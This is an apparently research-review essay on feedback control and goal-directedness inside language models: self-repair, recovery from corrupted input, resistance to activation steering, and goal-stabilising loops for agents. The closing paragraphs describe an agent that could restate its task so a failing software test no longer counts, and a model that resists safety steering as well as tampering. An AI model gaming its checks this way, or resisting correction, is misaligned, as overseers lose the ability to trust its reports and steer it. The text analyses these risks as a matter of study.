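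The next layer opposes small pushes selectively, cancelling them almost exactly along some directions and amplifying them by about half along others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several possible readings of a token and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For instance, a layer might produce hundreds, thousands and millions as readings of the end of "1,808,202". They haven't tested this explanation. They found the opposition in models with different kinds of normalisation, so normalisation alone doesn't account for it. GPT-2 lacks the pattern but still shows self-repair, so the two phenomena are at least partly separate.

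A stack of layers could still imitate a loop for a limited number of steps. If each of ten layers halved the error it received, about a thousandth would remain. Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative version of this idea, in which each layer improves a draft of the answer. One head would copy the right name and leave a signal that it had done so. If someone disabled that head, the signal would be missing, and a later head would copy the name instead. The heads would then coordinate through a shared variable, without a coordinator, much as narrowing blood vessels and shivering do.

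Researchers found some evidence of control-like behavior by adding an attention head's output to that same head's input, which can't happen in normal operation. Some heads then produced less, in proportion to how much was added, while others produced more. The heads that produced less respond to their own output as a negative feedback loop requires, although the model has no connection that completes the loop. However, Rushing and Nanda note that some basic types of head don't seem to have any backup, and that some tasks need several different heads working in a fixed order.

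The "entropy neurons" that Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues studied in 2024 are another candidate for control within a single pass. Ahmad and colleagues describe them as damping the model's confidence, but damping counts as control only if it responds to how confident the model is. An experimenter could test this by artificially raising the model's confidence and checking whether the neurons damp it more, then blocking the signal of that rise from reaching the neurons and checking whether the extra damping stops.

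### Recovery from damaged text

Models also tolerate corrupted input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often continued the sequence correctly, although their training had included no corrupted sequences. Disabling four, six or all eight attention heads in one layer made little difference to accuracy on average.

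A thermostat fails when someone disables its only sensor, so this robustness suggests redundancy more than a control loop. The sequences are redundant too. If half the numbers in a long run of even numbers are wrong, the rest still show the rule many times over, so a model can continue the run without detecting or repairing the errors.

Garg and Beck also restored the correct internal activity at various positions. In the lowest layer of the larger model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect on the answer as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring corrupted positions had almost no effect, because their information had already passed to other positions. Five ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift. In a forward-only network, a repair at a damaged position has to happen before the information moves on.

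### A loop that runs through the text

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed language models during text generation. They asked 38 practical questions and steered each answer towards an unrelated concept by adding a fixed pattern to the residual stream at every token. Another language model scored the answers for relevance. Without steering, average scores were between 88 and 92 out of 100. The researchers made the steering strong enough to lower the scores of first attempts to about 30.

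In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. Its output began with standing, sitting and lying, followed by a statement that it had made a mistake and then a reasonable explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering continued throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

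The Test for the Controlled Variable suits this case, with relevance to the question as the variable and steering as the disturbance. Relevance was far from steady. The model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its answer in 3.8%, while four smaller models improved theirs less than 1% of the time. Even if every recovery had raised relevance by 75 points, the average over all responses would have risen by less than 3. Steering lowered relevance by more than 60 points, so a loop that recovered 3 points would have a gain of only about 0.05. This estimate could be too low, because McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts and would have missed answers that gradually returned to the question without comment.

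The evidence about sensing is much stronger. The researchers took off-topic openings from steered answers and pasted them into the same model without steering. The off-topic text was then present without the disturbance that had caused it, much as ice held against a thermostat's sensor produces a cold reading in a warm room.

| Text in front of the model | Steering | Restarts | Restarts that succeed |
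|---|---|---|---|
| Its own normal answer | Off | 0% | – |
| Off-topic opening, pasted in | Off | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Its own off-topic opening | On | 2–3% | About 50% |

Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering inside its own layers. Its output becomes its input and changes what it does next, which is feedback in the strict sense. Steering makes restarts rarer and less successful, probably because it disturbs both the text and the parts of the model that read and write it.

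To find the sensing part, McKenzie and colleagues looked for internal features that respond differently depending on whether an answer belongs to its question or to another one. They found 26 and set them to zero during steering. Recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas the rate was 4.2% when random features with similar activity were set to zero. The fall is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But if these features were the whole sensor, recoveries should have almost disappeared. Other parts may also detect the drift, or some of the 26 may help to produce the restart rather than detect the need for it.

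A more direct test would replace a steered model's off-topic text with relevant text and count the restarts. The researchers ran a similar test to find out what keeps an answer on topic after a restart, but they measured relevance instead. On a separate scale, steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage generated without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own restarts. Relevant preceding text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. Some of the rest could be a selection effect, because the 54.5 average includes only answers that had recovered, while the other two include failures.

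The loop's strength also depends on instructions. A prompt instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction. Restarting could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that developers also use steering to make models safer, and the model can't tell the two apart.

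### Looking for goals inside a network

Even when a network contains a control loop, the loop's reference value may be hard to find. For Llama-3.3-70B, that value presumably depends on the question in the prompt. Some researchers have looked for signs of goals in the network itself.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness. They reason that a system has to look further ahead if only a few situations bring a reward. In small decision problems with ten states and four actions, they used a classifier to try to tell policies that earn rewards from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. That clue could mislead for control loops, because the illustrative body with two thresholds correctly does nothing at any temperature between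 them.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. One version learned from its errors on every token, and another from its errors on only one random token per text. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their internal activity. The classifier was then tested on models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, and it correctly placed a version that had learned from ten tokens per text between the other two.

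The classifier had therefore found something that carried over to new data, but it may not have been a goal. Learning from one token gives a model less training signal without giving it a more distant aim, so the classifier may have detected how much each version had changed during training. The classifier also couldn't identify what any of the models were aiming at.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals from weights instead of activity. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. Then they used a second classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

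For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and that one task requires a total factor of 6 and the other −6. Training might produce 2 and 3, or −2 and −3, for the first task, and 2 and −3, or −2 and 3, for the second. In both tasks, each weight is positive as often as negative, so we can always identify the task from the product of the weights but not from either weight alone.

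The experiment therefore shows that a simple classifier given only a network's weights can miss what the network does. The weights still contained that information, since running the networks on a few points from each task would have identified the tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to their classifiers. Sorting points into two clouds is also a very weak example of a goal, because the networks take no actions and have nothing to hold steady. We can infer little from this result about larger models' activity, from which Arghal and colleagues did recover a rough map of the grid their model was crossing.

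Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the experiment. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its goal would then depend partly on the fact that the yellow things around it are cheese, so studying its brain alone could not show that it was after cheese and not bananas. What a control loop controls also depends partly on its surroundings. A thermostat contains only a reading and a setting, and whether it controls the temperature of a bedroom or a greenhouse depends on where someone has installed it.

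A 2026 proposal, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, recommends changing a system's internal state instead of just reading it. The aim is to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from mechanisms that "store and stabilise goal information". Storing a goal and stabilising it are separate properties. To test for storage, an experimenter could change the state suspected of storing the goal and see whether the system then regulates towards a new target, as a thermostat does when someone turns its dial. To test for stabilisation, the experimenter could see whether the altered state changes back. An ordinary thermostat passes only the storage test, because nothing returns its dial to the original setting.

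### Building loops into AI agents

Some researchers want AI agents to stabilise their goals in this way. In a long task, the original instructions become a small part of a growing record of commands, results and error messages, and the agent may drift from them. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose two loops to prevent this, based on Ashby's homeostat. A fast loop keeps the agent close to its current goal by repeating the instructions, maintaining an explicit list of goals, and replanning whenever a monitor detects that the agent is straying. If the agent keeps straying, a slow loop reformulates the goal, breaks it into new steps or asks a person.

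Only some of this is feedback. Repeating the instructions every hundred steps isn't, because it happens whether or not the agent has drifted. The monitor does detect drift, but it has to be reliable when the agent isn't. If it relied on the same model and the same record, it could go wrong together with the agent, just as steering made Llama-3.3-70B worse at detecting that it was off topic. Wang and colleagues also warn of "feedback blindness", in which a model repeats its earlier plan without using the result it has just received.

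The slow loop raises a harder problem because it can remove an error by changing the goal. A householder who can't heat a room above 15 °C can remove the error by turning the dial down to 15 °C. An agent that repeatedly fails a software test could likewise restate its task so that the test no longer counts, and the monitor would then show no error. Judging whether a new goal is acceptable therefore requires a criterion other than the size of the error. Of the three responses that Wang and colleagues suggest for the slow loop, only asking a person brings in a judgement from outside the agent.
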